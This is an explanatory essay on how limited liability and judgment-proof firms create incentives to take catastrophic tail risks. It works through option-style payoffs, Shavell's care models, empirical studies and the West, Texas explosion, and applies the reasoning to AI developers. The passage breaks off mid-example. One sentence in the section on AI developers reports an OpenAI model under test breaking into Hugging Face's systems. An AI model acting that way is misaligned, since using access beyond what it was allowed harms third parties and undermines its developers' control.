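# Convex payoffs, limited liability and incentives to take catastrophic risks

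## Who gains and who loses when a company risks a disaster

When a company risks a very large accident, the people who choose the risk are mostly not the people who would suffer from it. Owners and managers collect the profit if all goes well. If it goes badly, the owners lose what they invested, and lenders, taxpayers or the people hurt bear any losses beyond what the company can pay. A gamble can therefore look good to the company but be bad for society as a whole. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s, first in companies that borrow, later in companies that cause accidents, and more urgently in banks after 2008. Writers on AI policy now apply the same reasoning to companies that build advanced AI systems.

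### Who gets paid, and in what order

A company must first pay the fixed amounts it has promised, such as wages to employees, bills to suppliers and interest to lenders. Shareholders, who own the company, keep whatever remains. Managers receive a fixed salary, but also bonuses and shares whose value rises with the company's results.

The order in which a company's claimants are paid matters mainly in bankruptcy, when there may not be enough for everyone. According to an *Investor Bulletin* from the SEC, the US stock-market regulator, bondholders, suppliers and employees are all paid before holders of common stock, whose shares are by then probably worthless. People injured by the company become creditors when a court awards them damages, though they never agreed to lend it anything. *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (Hansmann and Kraakman, 1991) explains that in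 the United States these injured people are paid after secured lenders, who have a legal claim on particular assets, and share what is left with the ordinary creditors.

Suppose a failed company's assets sell for $100 million. It owes $60 million on a secured bank loan, $20 million to suppliers and $180 million to accident victims under a court award. The bank takes its $60 million first. The other $40 million has to cover claims of $200 million, so suppliers and victims get 20 cents on the dollar, which is $4 million for the suppliers and $36 million for the victims. Shareholders get nothing, but limited liability means they don't have to pay the missing $160 million.

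That last fact is limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose what they invested in a company but owe nothing more for its debts or the harm it does. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Agency costs and the theory of the firm*, point out that the rule moves risk to creditors rather than removing it. They argue that the rule survives because, without it, every shareholder would have to monitor the company's debts and the wealth of all the other shareholders, and paying lenders a somewhat higher interest rate may well be cheaper.

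Lenders can see the risk and charge a higher interest rate for it, but outsiders who have no contract with the company, such as a family living next to the plant, cannot. Hansmann and Kraakman argue for this reason that the usual defences of limited liability fail when the claim comes from an accident. They concede that the question depends on facts the available evidence could not settle, but they put the burden of proof on those who want to keep limited liability in these cases.

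### A payoff that stops falling

Limited liability gives shareholders a convex payoff, meaning that their reward grows with good results but stops falling once results get bad enough. Wider swings in results can therefore raise their average reward. Suppose a company owes its lenders 100 and has to choose between two projects. The safe one will leave the company worth 110. The risky one will leave it worth either 60 or 160, at even odds, so the average is also 110. Shareholders get 10 from the safe project. From the risky one, they get 60 half the time and nothing the other half, an average of 30. The extra 20 comes from the lenders, whose average falls from 100 to 80.

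Jensen and Meckling compare shareholders to people playing poker with borrowed money and very little of their own. They also note that lenders limit such gambling, because nobody will lend $100 million to a business whose owner has put in $10,000.

The shape of the payoff matters most for tail risk, a small probability of a very large loss. A company that runs a 1% risk of disaster each year has about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one. During those years, its accounts show the profits but not the risk.

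### Care, and two rules about who pays

Care is the money or time a company spends to make an accident less likely or less severe. More care is not always better. In *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, Shavell (2002) gives an example in which an accident would do harm of 100 and the injurer chooses how careful to be. He compares the choices by their expected value, which is the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability.

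| Care taken | Cost of care | Chance of accident | Expected harm | Injurer's total cost, strict liability | Injurer's total cost, negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15% | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Moderate | 3 | 10% | 10 | 13 | 3 |
| High | 6 | 8% | 8 | 14 | 6 |

Moderate care is best here. Going from no care to moderate care costs 3 and reduces expected harm by 5, while going from moderate to high care costs another 3 and reduces it by only 2 more.

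Under strict liability, the injurer pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. Its costs then equal everyone's combined costs, so it picks moderate care. Under negligence, the injurer pays only if it took less care than the law requires. If courts require moderate care, the injurer again picks moderate, because 3 is less than 15. Most accident claims in the United States rest on negligence. However, American courts apply strict liability to some activities that remain seriously dangerous even when everybody takes precautions, and Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, gives dynamite blasting and handling nuclear waste as examples. Strict liability is also easier for courts to apply, because the judge needs to know how large the loss was but not how much care would have been right.

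Both columns depend on an assumption which Shavell puts in a footnote and takes up later: the injurer can actually pay.

### The launch example

The result changes a good deal without that assumption. Suppose a company has assets of $100 billion and no debts. It can launch a product that has a 99% chance of earning $20 billion and a 1% chance of earning nothing and causing $5 trillion in harm. Strict liability applies, but the company is judgment-proof, meaning that it can't pay in full the damages a court could award. The most it can lose is its $100 billion.

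| | No accident (99%) | Accident (1%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | +20 | −100 | +18.8 |
| People harmed | 0 | −4,900 | −49.0 |
| Everyone together | +20 | −5,000 | −30.2 |

For society as a whole, the expected result is 0.99 × 20 − 0.01 × 5,000 = −30.2. For the company, it is 0.99 × 20 − 0.01 × 100 = +18.8, so the company launches. The difference of 49 comes from the 1% chance of 4,900 in uncollectable damages.

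The company would go on launching as long as the chance of an accident stayed below one in six. For everyone together, the product is worth having only if that chance is below about one in 250. Between those two figures, the company and the public want opposite things, and the range is wide enough that a rather poor estimate of the risk would not change the company's decision. A larger disaster would not change it either. If the damage were 50,000 instead of 5,000, the company's expected payoff would still be +18.8. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives a similar early example, in which an electric utility with assets of $100 million decides to build a nuclear plant that could do billions in damage.

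Borrowing makes matters slightly worse. If 60 of the 100 came from a secured lender, the shareholders would have only 40 at stake and their expected gain would rise to 19.4, while the victims would have 40 to share instead of 100. Under a negligence rule, a company that took all the care the law required would owe nothing after the accident, so it would still have an expected gain of 19.8 from launching.

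The example leaves out some things that could weaken its conclusion. It counts the company's profit as the product's only benefit. If customers also gained about 31 beyond what they pay, the launch would be worthwhile for society. The owners may also have more to lose than the 100, because a company that fails loses its future profits, which economists call its franchise value. Owners who expect large future profits have a reason for caution, but in the example those profits would have to be worth more than 1,880 for the owners to call off the launch.

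### Three claims that need separate evidence

People who use this argument often treat three claims as one: that the payoff is lopsided, that people respond to it, and that their response explains actual disasters.

The lopsided payoff follows from law and arithmetic. Anyone who knows a company's assets, its insurance and the harm it could do can check this without studying behaviour.

Managers may not act on an incentive to take risks, because they may fear for their reputations or lenders may watch them closely. Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2019), in *For Richer, for Poorer*, test whether they do, using New England banks between 1867 and 1880. Shareholders of those banks could lose their investment and then the same amount again. New marriage laws protected the separate property of wives, but only in marriages made after the laws took effect, so two bank presidents of the same age in the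 same state could have quite different amounts at stake. Banks whose presidents had this protection borrowed more relative to their capital, broke lending rules more often and lost more in the depression of the 1870s. This is good evidence that personal exposure changes conduct, but it comes from small banks without deposit insurance, where the losses fell on depositors who could take their money elsewhere. For accidents, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports strong evidence of a similar effect in studies of environmental liability, though it notes some complications in the research.

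It is harder to establish whether the incentive caused a particular disaster, as an explosion in Texas shows. On April 17, 2013, a fire at the West Fertilizer Company set off its store of ammonium nitrate, killing 15 people and injuring more than 260. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *West Fertilizer Company Fire and Explosion* (2016) puts insurance-related losses at about $230 million. The company's liability policy covered at most $1 million. Texas did not require fertilizer facilities to carry liability insurance, although it required operators of amusement rides to carry $1.5 million. Many residents had no insurance and turned to charities and the federal government, which provided more than $16 million, over half of it as loans.

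The payoff was certainly lopsided, and some of the evidence suggests that this caused the explosion. A lawyer for the insurer told an investigator that a $1 million policy did not call for much on-site inspection. After a fire at another Texas fertilizer store in 2009, that store's insurer made the owner rebuild in concrete instead of wood, so an insurer with a reason to inspect could change how a company stored fertilizer. But the Chemical Safety Board also describes firefighters who did not expect an explosion, an earlier insurer whose surveys overlooked the ammonium nitrate, the lack of a state fire code, and a town that had grown up around the plant. An owner who does not know that fertilizer can explode will store it the same way under any liability rule. To blame the incentive, one would have to show that a company with more to lose would have acted differently, and the gap between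 $1 million and $230 million is not enough to show that.

### Where the argument came from

The earliest version of this argument comes from corporate finance in the 1970s. Jensen and Meckling drew on the new mathematics of options, in which a share in an indebted company resembles a right to buy the company back from its lenders. That right gains value as the possible outcomes spread out, at the lenders' expense. In the 1980s, economists studying accident law extended the analysis to harm done to strangers. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, credit Summers (1983), Landes and Posner (1984) and Shavell (1986) with the first analyses of how an injurer's insolvency weakens its incentive to take precautions. The financial crisis of 2008 then turned attention to bankers. As Koudijs and colleagues recount, many commentators blamed managers' lack of personal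 exposure and proposed remedies such as taking back past bonuses when a bank makes a loss. The worry was much older, and for decades before the 1930s most American bank shareholders had faced the same double liability as those of the New England banks.

The argument is now applied to AI developers because some people fear that their systems could cause very great harm. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, argues that no single developer could pay for a true catastrophe and that competition gives developers a further reason to rush. The question of who pays became less hypothetical in July 2026, after an OpenAI model under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that it was responsible. Porcaro acknowledges that the reported loss of data was fairly harmless, but he used the case to argue for strict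 liability, while admitting that courts have traditionally kept that rule for physical harm.

American officials have since turned to liability as well. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a congressional committee that the best way to guarantee safety was to hold AI creators liable for what they build (Bracken, 2026, *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). A month later, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House preferred lawsuits to new safety rules and that experts doubted existing law covers AI agents acting on their own. Even if the law does cover them, victims who win in court can collect only what the company and its insurers have, which in the launch example is two cents on the dollar.

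## Why limited liability can make shareholders prefer riskier projects

Suppose a company is worth V on the day its debt falls due, and it owes D. Its shareholders receive max(V − D, 0), the larger of V − D and zero. Its lenders receive the smaller of V and D.

### A share as an option

A call option is the right to buy something at a fixed price. Its holder uses it if the thing turns out to be worth more than that price, and otherwise lets it lapse. Black and Scholes (1973), in *The Pricing of Options and Corporate Liabilities*, derived a formula for valuing these options and pointed out that shares have the same structure. In their example, a company has bonds due in ten years and will sell all its assets then. The bondholders in effect own the assets, and the shareholders have an option to buy them back for the face value of the bonds. If the assets are worth less than that, the shareholders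 let the option lapse and the bondholders keep the assets. Merton (1973), in *On the pricing of corporate debt*, developed the idea into a method for pricing company debt, which researchers still use to estimate how likely a company is to default.

Wider swings in value make an option worth more because its holder profits from the good extremes and can ignore the bad ones. Suppose a company owes 80 and will be worth 100 on average, with even odds of ending up above or below that average by a fixed amount, the swing. If the swing is 20 or less, the company can always pay its debt, and shareholders receive 20 on average. With a swing of 40, the company is worth either 140 or 60, and shareholders receive 30 on average. With a swing of 60, they receive 40. Wider swings therefore help shareholders only once the bad result is too small to cover the debt.

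The owners' payoff, max(V − D, 0), equals (V − D) + max(D − V, 0). The first term is what owners would get if they had to pay every debt in full. The second is the shortfall that limited liability lets them leave unpaid, and it creates the whole incentive to gamble. Millon argues in *Piercing the Corporate Veil, Financial Responsibility, and the Limits of Limited Liability* that limited liability is best understood as a subsidy to business investment at the expense of creditors. The size of that subsidy is the average of the second term.

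### A gamble that destroys value

Suppose the company that owes 80 has to choose between two projects. The safe one will leave it worth 100. The risky one will leave it worth either 150 or 40, at even odds.

| | Shareholders | Lenders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe project | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Risky project, good result | 70 | 80 | 150 |
| Risky project, bad result | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Risky project, average | 35 | 60 | 95 |

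Shareholders prefer the risky project, although it is worth 5 less in total. The lenders lose 20, of which the shareholders gain 15. Economists call this risk shifting, which means choosing a riskier project because someone else bears part of the possible loss.

The shareholders would still prefer the risky project at much worse odds, as long as the chance of a good result was above two in seven, or about 29%. At those odds, the project is worth only about 71. It is better than the safe project for shareholders and lenders combined only if the chance is above about 55%. If the company owed less than 50, however, its shareholders would bear most of the bad result themselves and would choose the safe project.

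### Companies close to insolvency

The incentive is strongest in a company that is already worth less than it owes. Suppose a company owes 80 but would be worth only 70 if it carried on carefully. Its shareholders would get nothing, so they gain from any gamble that might bring the company's value above 80. A gamble with a 10% chance of leaving the company worth 100 and a 90% chance of leaving it worth 20 would raise the shareholders' average payoff from 0 to 2 and lower the lenders' from 70 to 26.

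Many American savings institutions gambled in roughly this way in the 1980s. *Banks with Something to Lose* (Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan, 1996) describes how rising interest rates reduced the value of the mortgages they held, and therefore the owners' capital. Many then used insured deposits to buy junk bonds and commercial property. Depositors had little reason to object because the insurance covered them. Taxpayers eventually rescued the insurance fund.

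Shareholders in such a company may also refuse to fund a profitable investment if only the lenders would benefit, a point Jensen and Meckling credit to Myers. If a company owes 80 and is worth 60, a repair that costs 5 and raises its value to 75 is worthwhile, but the shareholders would pay for it and the lenders would collect the gain.

### How lenders protect themselves

Lenders know this, and much of Jensen and Meckling's account concerns the consequences. An owner sells bonds by promising to take the safe project, then switches to the risky one. Lenders who believe the promise pay 80 for bonds that turn out to be worth 60 (leaving interest aside), while those who expect the switch pay only 60. In the second case, the owner has 60 in cash and shares worth 35, for a total of 95, compared with 100 if lenders could trust the owner to take the safe project. The owner, not the lenders, therefore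 bears the loss of 5.

A higher interest rate compensates lenders for the gamble but does not prevent it. To get back 80 on average from the risky project, lenders would have to demand a repayment of 120, because half the time they would receive only 40. An owner who has to repay 120 gets nothing from the safe project and an average of 15 from the risky one, so the owner still prefers the risky one. If the owner could make a binding promise to take the safe project, lenders would demand only 80 and the owner would keep 20.

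Owners therefore have a reason to accept covenants, which are promises written into a loan contract. Jensen and Meckling mention limits on dividends and further borrowing, and requirements to keep enough working capital. Limits on dividends matter because, as Black and Scholes observe, shareholders could otherwise sell the company's assets, pay themselves the proceeds and leave the bonds worthless. Covenants cannot cover everything, and Jensen and Meckling think complete protection would need terms so detailed that the lenders would practically be managing the company.

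### Damages as a debt that nobody agreed to

Accident victims have no such contract. Suppose a company with no loans has assets of V, causes harm of H and owes damages for all of it. Its shareholders keep max(V − H, 0), so H affects their payoff in the same way that D did before. If the company also has loans, its shareholders keep max(V − D − H, 0).

In the launch example, the expected results for the company and for everyone differ by 49. This difference is the average shortfall that the shareholders could leave unpaid. It is the second part of the split formula, with H in place of D.

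Damages are harder to control than loans because the loan contract fixes D in advance, while H depends on what the company does afterwards. Outsiders also cannot charge the company for the risk beforehand, so its owner gains nothing from promising them a safer storage shed. In *Limited Liability and the Corporation*, Easterbrook and Fischel (1985) find some appeal in the idea that creditors should bear risk because they may be better informed about it. But they note that this does not explain why investors need not put in more capital for involuntary creditors.

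Accident victims get some indirect protection from lenders, because a lender who stops a company from gambling may also stop it from causing an accident. But a secured lender can expect to be paid before the victims, so it has much less reason to worry about accidents than about bad investments.

Schley, who opposes abolishing limited liability, thinks the problem is imaginary. He argues that shareholders are largely unable to shift costs onto creditors, and he questions whether there are many uncompensated victims. Some certainly exist, as the explosion in West, Texas, showed. A shortage of past victims is also weak evidence when disasters are very rare, because we would expect few victims even if companies were taking far too much risk.

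### Volatile projects and rare disasters

The option argument is often summarised as "shareholders like volatility", which can mislead when the danger is a tail risk. For example, a company with assets of 100 and no debt might choose between two projects. One is volatile, gaining or losing 30 each year with equal probability. The other gains 2 a year in 999 years out of 1,000, and in the remaining year it causes harm of 10,000.

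| | Average for shareholders | Average for everyone together |
|---|---|---|
| Volatile project | 0 | 0 |
| Tail-risk project | +1.9 | −8.0 |

The company can cover the volatile project's loss of 30, so in any one year limited liability doesn't make that project more attractive to shareholders. They have a strong reason to favor the other project, because limited liability means they bear only 100 of its 10,000 loss.

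Investors who judge risk by past swings in earnings will even consider the tail-risk project the safer of the two. A modest profit is enough to attract shareholders, even without the chance of a huge prize, if somebody else bears most of the rare loss.

Making the owners put in more money is also less effective here. If the company's assets doubled to 200, the shareholders' average gain would fall only from 1.9 to 1.8. In the model of banks in *Capital Regulation and Tail Risk* (Perotti, Ratnovski and Vlahu, 2011), tail-risk assets undermine the traditional result that more capital makes a bank more careful. Extra capital may even encourage tail risk, because it lets a bank have an ordinary bad year without falling below the regulator's minimum.

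### What holds shareholders back

So far we have assumed that the company makes a single decision, pays everyone and closes. Real companies usually hope to stay in business, and they would lose their franchise value if they failed. Demsetz and colleagues count only profits beyond all costs, including the cost of capital, as franchise value.

In the example with debts of 80, suppose the company has a franchise value of F, which it keeps only if it can pay its lenders. The safe project is now worth 20 + F to shareholders, and the risky one is worth 35 + F/2. Shareholders choose the safe project if F is more than 30. For the tail-risk project, F would have to be about 1,900, or nineteen times the company's assets, because the chance of losing it is only one in a thousand.

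Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, used franchise value, the value of a bank's charter, to explain why serious trouble began among American banks only in the early 1980s, even though fixed-price deposit insurance had given them a reason to gamble for about fifty years. Keeley argued that growing competition had reduced franchise value, and that banks responded by buying riskier assets and holding less capital.

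Demsetz and colleagues found that, among more than 100 bank holding companies from 1986 to 1994, those with high franchise value held more capital and had less volatile share prices. They were about as inclined as the others to make risky loans, but spread those loans more widely. This is decent evidence about ordinary risk, but a company's share price can be stable from week to week even if the company carries a tail risk. A company that has not yet built a franchise has little to protect. Demsetz and colleagues imagine such a bank lending to a risky start-up, getting lucky, and becoming cautious only once it has a profitable client to lose.

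Owners may also be cautious because they have most of their wealth in one company. An investor with shares in a hundred companies can judge a gamble by its average payoff, but a founder who owns little else may well prefer a certain 20 to a coin toss between 70 and nothing. Jensen and Meckling note that managers whose skills are worth most in their present company also have a reason to avoid bankruptcy, even when shareholders would gain from the risk. This caution is limited by what the founder or manager could lose, which is the same whether an accident does harm of 1,000 or 100,000.

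Reputation matters to any company that expects to borrow again. Jensen and Meckling acknowledged that an owner who had exploited earlier lenders would get worse terms later. That prospect deters owners less when a company is about to fail, because there may be no later loan.

### Gilje's test among oil and gas companies

*Do Firms Engage in Risk-Shifting?* (Gilje, 2016) tested whether indebted companies take more risk, using a sample of 184 American oil and gas companies. The industry suits the question because companies must report their spending on exploratory and development wells separately. Exploratory wells look for new fields or reservoirs, and 26.4% of those in the sample failed. Development wells go into reservoirs already known to be productive, and only 4.3% failed. A well usually takes between one and a few months to drill, so a lucky find could plausibly rescue a company in trouble.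 Risk shifting should therefore be at least as likely here as in other industries.

Gilje found the opposite. The quarter of companies with the most debt put a smaller share of their investment into exploration, and the difference was 21.6% of the average share. In a 2015 draft, he reported a drop of 23.8% in the year before a bankruptcy, although the sample contained only 16 bankruptcies.

These figures could have another explanation, because a company that plans to drill safer wells may feel able to borrow more. Gilje therefore looked at two sudden falls in energy prices, in 1998 and 2008. In January 2008, oil futures for that December traded at about $94 a barrel, but the price turned out to be about $41. Such falls hurt some companies more than others with similar initial debts, depending on their mix of oil and gas. Using Merton's method, Gilje estimated that the probability of default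 rose from 3% to 44% in the 36 hardest-hit cases, and from 4% to 18% in a matched comparison group.

The hardest-hit companies then cut exploration relative to the others. In the 2015 draft, the relative cut was 9 to 24 percentage points of total investment, depending on the comparison group. The average company in the sample spent 32% of its investment on exploration. Gilje found no such difference around 2001 and 2005, when there was no comparable shock.

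The cuts were largest among companies with bank loans, debts due soon, and more or stricter financial covenants. None of the covenants restricted exploration directly, but a company close to breaching one has to be careful about its finances. Gilje did not assign companies to these groups at random, so this is weaker evidence than the main result, but it fits Jensen and Meckling's argument that lenders will try to control risk-taking.

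This is a serious problem for the simple prediction that more debt means more risk, but less so for the argument about accidents. A dry well is an ordinary business loss, and the lenders who stood to lose from it could use contracts and lawyers to protect themselves.

Other studies' findings on lending also conflict with Gilje's, and Chen and Duchin describe the evidence on risk shifting as mixed. *Empirical Evidence on Corporate Risk‐Shifting* reports that companies' operating risk rose after they issued debt, and rose more among those with lower credit ratings. *In the Path of the Storm* (Aretz, Banerjee and Pryshchepa, 2019) studied American industrial companies hit by hurricanes. Moderately distressed companies moved into riskier and less valuable lines of business, as the theory predicts. Highly distressed companies should have had the strongest incentive to do so, but they did not,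 because they had breached their covenants and their creditors had taken control.

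## Why a company takes too little care when harm exceeds its assets

Creditors who can take over a failing company can stop it from gambling with their money. People living near its plant have no such power, so the law tries to make the company careful by threatening it with damages. In 1986, Shavell showed how that threat weakens when the harm exceeds the company's assets.

### How much care a company chooses

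Suppose the company in the launch example can make its product safer before releasing it. Let x be what it spends on care, p(x) the chance of an accident at that level of care, and h the harm an accident would do. The total expected cost to everyone is x + p(x)h, and the best level of care minimizes this sum.

As before, h is 5,000 (in billions of dollars) and the chance of an accident is 1% if the company takes no care. Assume that p(x) = 0.01e^(−0.5x), so every 1.4 or so spent on care halves the chance. Each extra dollar of care reduces expected harm by less than the one before, and the best level of care is where one more dollar reduces it by exactly one dollar. That happens when 0.005e^(−0.5x) × h = 1, which gives x = 2 ln(0.005h), or about 6.4 when h is 5,000.

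Under strict liability, a company that could pay any award would also spend 6.4 on care. But a company whose assets, y, are smaller than the harm, h, can lose only y. If it is risk-neutral, meaning that it judges a gamble by its average result, it minimises x + p(x)y instead and spends 2 ln(0.005y).

| Company's assets | Care chosen | Chance of an accident | Expected cost to the company | Expected cost to everyone |
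|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 6.4 | 1 in 2,500 | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1 in 500 | 5.2 | 13.2 |
| 100 | 0 | 1 in 100 | 1.0 | 50.0 |

The company with 1,000 in assets spends half as much on care as it should and is five times as likely to have an accident. The company with 100 spends nothing, because its first dollar of care would reduce expected harm by $25 but its own expected damages by only 50 cents. In this example, a company with assets below 200 would lose money by spending anything on care.

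As with the decision to launch, a larger disaster would not change how much care the company takes. If the harm were 50,000, the best level of spending on care would rise to about 11, but the company with assets of 1,000 would still spend 3.2. Franchise value increases care somewhat. Owners with assets of 100 and future profits worth another 400 would have 500 at stake and would spend about 1.8.

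### Why negligence works better, at least on paper

Now suppose courts apply a negligence rule that requires a company to spend 6.4 on care. The company can spend 6.4 and owe nothing after an accident, or spend less and risk having to pay damages.

The company with 1,000 ignores the standard because doing so costs it 5.2 on average. A company with 2,000 complies because ignoring the standard would cost it 6.6 on average. Companies switch to complying at assets of about 1,840, a little over a third of the harm. Under strict liability, a company would need the full 5,000 before it would spend 6.4. Shavell attributes the difference to the stronger incentive under negligence, where proper care frees a company from liability altogether. Under strict liability, care only makes the company less likely to have to pay.

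This advantage may disappear if courts also ask whether the company's negligence caused the accident. Suppose the company with assets of 2,000 spends only 4.6, the amount it would choose under strict liability. Its chance of an accident is then 1 in 1,000, compared with 1 in 2,500 if it had met the standard. So four in ten of its accidents would have happened anyway. If it can avoid paying for those, the average cost of ignoring the standard falls from 6.6 to 5.8, and the company no longer complies. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan show that, in a model like this one, a judgment-proof company then takes the same care under both rules. Real courts probably fall between ignoring causation and fully accounting for it, because it is often hard to prove after a disaster that proper care would have made no difference.

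A more surprising proposal is to require less care from companies that cannot pay. Ganuza and Gomez (2004), in *Optimal Negligence Rule under Limited Liability*, show that a lower standard can produce more care. The company with assets of 1,000 ignores a standard of 6.4 and spends 3.2. It would comply if courts required slightly less than 5.2, because ignoring the standard would cost it 5.2. The expected cost to everyone would fall from 13.2 to about 8.9. However, the court would have to know the company's assets, and the causation problem applies here too. Dari-Mattiacci (2004), in *Soft Negligence and Cause in Fact*, finds that once courts consider causation, the lower standard no longer increases care that makes accidents less likely. It still increases care that makes them less severe.

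### Whether to go ahead at all

A company also has to decide whether to undertake the activity at all. Under strict liability, the company with assets of 1,000 goes ahead if its benefit from the activity is more than 5.2. Given how little care it will take, the activity is worthwhile for society as a whole only if the benefit is more than 13.2. The company with assets of 100 goes ahead if the benefit is more than 1, although the activity is worthwhile for society only if the benefit is more than 50.

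A negligence rule does not solve this problem. A company that meets the standard pays 6.4 for care and nothing for accidents, so it goes ahead whenever the benefit is more than 6.4, even though victims still face an expected loss of 2. The rule therefore encourages too much dangerous activity even among companies rich enough to pay, and a lack of assets makes it worse, as Shavell notes.

The two decisions interact in the launch example. Launching without care gave everyone together an expected loss of 30.2. If the company spent 6.4 on care, the expected total would be a gain of about 11.6, so the product is worth having if its maker is careful. But the company's own expected gain would fall from 18.8 to about 13.5. Under strict liability, the company has no reason to give up about 5 to make everyone together almost 42 better off.

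### Why these companies avoid full insurance

An insurer can pay damages that the company can't, but the company has less reason to buy full insurance because part of the premium would protect other people. In Shavell's example, someone with assets of $30,000 might cause harm of $100,000. Seven-tenths of the premium for full insurance would cover the $70,000 that this person would not have had to pay without insurance.

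The company with assets of 1,000 is in the same position. Suppose an insurer can check the company's care and charges a premium equal to the expected damages. With care of 6.4, the premium for full cover would be 2, for a total cost of 8.4. Without insurance, the company's expected cost is 5.2, so a risk-neutral company would not buy the policy.

An owner who dislikes risk might buy liability insurance, but only with enough assets to protect. In Shavell's model, such an owner buys no cover below a certain level of assets and full cover above it, as long as the insurer can see how careful the company is. If the insurer can't see this, full cover would leave the company no reason to take any care, so the premium would have to rise to 50. Owners would then buy partial cover at most.

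Shavell's model has only one possible size of accident. He notes that partial cover may be the best choice when losses vary in size, which may help explain why companies such as the fertilizer store in West, Texas, carry small policies against large dangers. Under a negligence rule, companies in the model buy no insurance because they can avoid liability by meeting the standard of care, but uncertainty about what a court will decide could change that. Because voluntary insurance falls short in these ways, some laws require insurance or a minimum level of assets. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) examines the effects of these remedies.

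### When care uses up the money for damages

All these calculations assume that spending on care does not reduce the assets available for damages. This is reasonable if care takes effort rather than money, or if a liability cap rather than the company's wealth limits what it must pay. But a company that buys a sprinkler system has less cash left for victims. Shavell mentioned this effect in a footnote and thought it unimportant.

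Beard (1990), in *Bankruptcy and Care Choice*, showed that when spending on care reduces a company's assets, a company facing bankruptcy may take too much care or too little. Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest (2004), in *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?*, describe the reason for the excess as a subsidy from the victims. If an accident will bankrupt the company, every dollar it has already spent on care is a dollar that victims cannot collect. If the chance of such an accident is 30%, victims lose on average about 30 cents for each dollar spent on care. This makes care cheaper for the company, although a very poor company still cannot spend more than it has.

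The subsidy is tiny when accidents are rare, because the company benefits from it only if an accident happens. In this example, where the chance of an accident is never above 1%, including the subsidy changes the care chosen by the company with 1,000 by less than 0.01. So Shavell's simplification is harmless for tail risks, but it could mislead in a business where serious accidents are common.

### Preventing accidents and limiting their size

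Shavell's model also assumes that care makes an accident less likely but has no effect on how bad it is, and this assumption matters more for disasters. It suits a pilot trying to avoid a crash, but many safety measures limit the damage instead. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest (2003) compare four kinds of precaution under strict liability in *Judgment Proofness under Four Different Precaution Technologies*.

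| What care does | Example | Company with few assets | Company with more assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes accidents less likely | A pilot's attention | Too little | More, but still too little until it can pay for the harm |
| Makes harm smaller | Less noise at night | None | The best level |
| Does both at once | Driving more slowly | Too little | The best level |
| Does each through a separate measure | A ship's navigation equipment and its lifeboats | Too little prevention, no lifeboats | Too much prevention and no lifeboats, then the best level of both |

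A company faces an all-or-nothing choice when care can reduce the harm from an accident but not its probability. Suppose the probability is 1%, and care at level x reduces the harm from 5,000 to 5,000e^(−0.5x). The best level of care is again about 6.4, which reduces the harm to 200.

A company that expects an accident to bankrupt it gains nothing from reducing the harm from 5,000 to 3,000, because it loses all its assets either way. Its only sensible choices are to spend nothing on care or to spend enough to stay solvent after an accident. With assets of 500, spending nothing costs it 5 on average, while the best level of care would cost 8.4 (6.4 for the care and an average of 2 in damages). It therefore spends nothing, even though that care would have reduced the harm to 200, which it could have paid in full. With assets of 1,000, spending nothing would cost 10 on average, so the company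 spends the 6.4 on care. It switches from one choice to the other when its assets reach about 844.

This result is better than the one for prevention, where the company with 1,000 chose only half the proper level. But a small loss of assets can take a company from full care to none. A negligence rule lowers the asset level at which this happens from about 844 to about 644, and Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan find that questions about causation do not remove this advantage. Punitive damages, which courts set above the actual harm, may have the opposite effect. Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest point out that these damages make it more expensive to stay solvent, so a company may choose to risk bankruptcy instead.

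If one measure affects both the chance and the size of an accident, a company with few assets takes too little care, though it may still take some. It has a reason to avoid the accident but no reason to reduce its size. Once the company's assets pass a threshold, its care jumps to the best level.

Suppose a company can buy prevention and containment (measures that limit the harm) separately. Spending 4 on containment reduces the harm of an accident from 5,000 to 500, and prevention works as in the first example. The best plan for society is to buy the containment and spend about 1.8 on prevention, at a total expected cost of 7.8.

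| | Best plan | Plan chosen by a company with 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | 4.0 | 0 |
| Prevention | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| Expected harm | 2.0 | 10.0 |
| Expected cost to everyone | 7.8 | 13.2 |
| Expected cost to the company | 7.8 | 5.2 |

The company skips containment because victims would receive most of the benefit. Without containment, an accident would cost it all of its 1,000 instead of 500, so it spends more on preventing one. In this example, every company with assets between 500 and about 3,700 overspends on prevention and buys no containment. An inspector who looked only at prevention would think such a company unusually careful. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest show that this combination can occur even when spending on care does not reduce the assets available for victims, so it does not depend on the subsidy that Beard identified.

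This is a serious problem for catastrophic risks, because containment determines whether an accident becomes a catastrophe. A company can have a good safety record and a large prevention budget and still be badly prepared for an accident it fails to prevent.

### Borrowing to put assets out of reach

So far we have assumed that the company's assets are fixed, but its owners have some control over how much victims can collect. *Strategic Judgment Proofing* (Che and Spier, 2008) opens with the example of New York taxis. Taxi and livery accidents in the city rose by 41% in the 1990s, and many victims who won in court could not collect. Most cabs had minimal insurance, and their owners' main asset was the medallion, a licence to operate worth about $275,000. Owners often borrowed so much against it that little of its value was left for victims. Owners of large fleets also split them into many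 small companies with two or three medallions each.

Che and Spier explain the incentive with an example. An owner borrows $300 to buy a taxi medallion, which keeps its value, and will earn $200 in fares. There is a 10% chance of an accident that does $1,000 of harm. If the loan is secured on the medallion, the lender is sure to get the $300 back and charges no interest (the example sets the riskless rate at zero). After an accident, the lender takes the medallion and the victim gets the $200. The owner's expected gain is therefore $180 (90% of $200).

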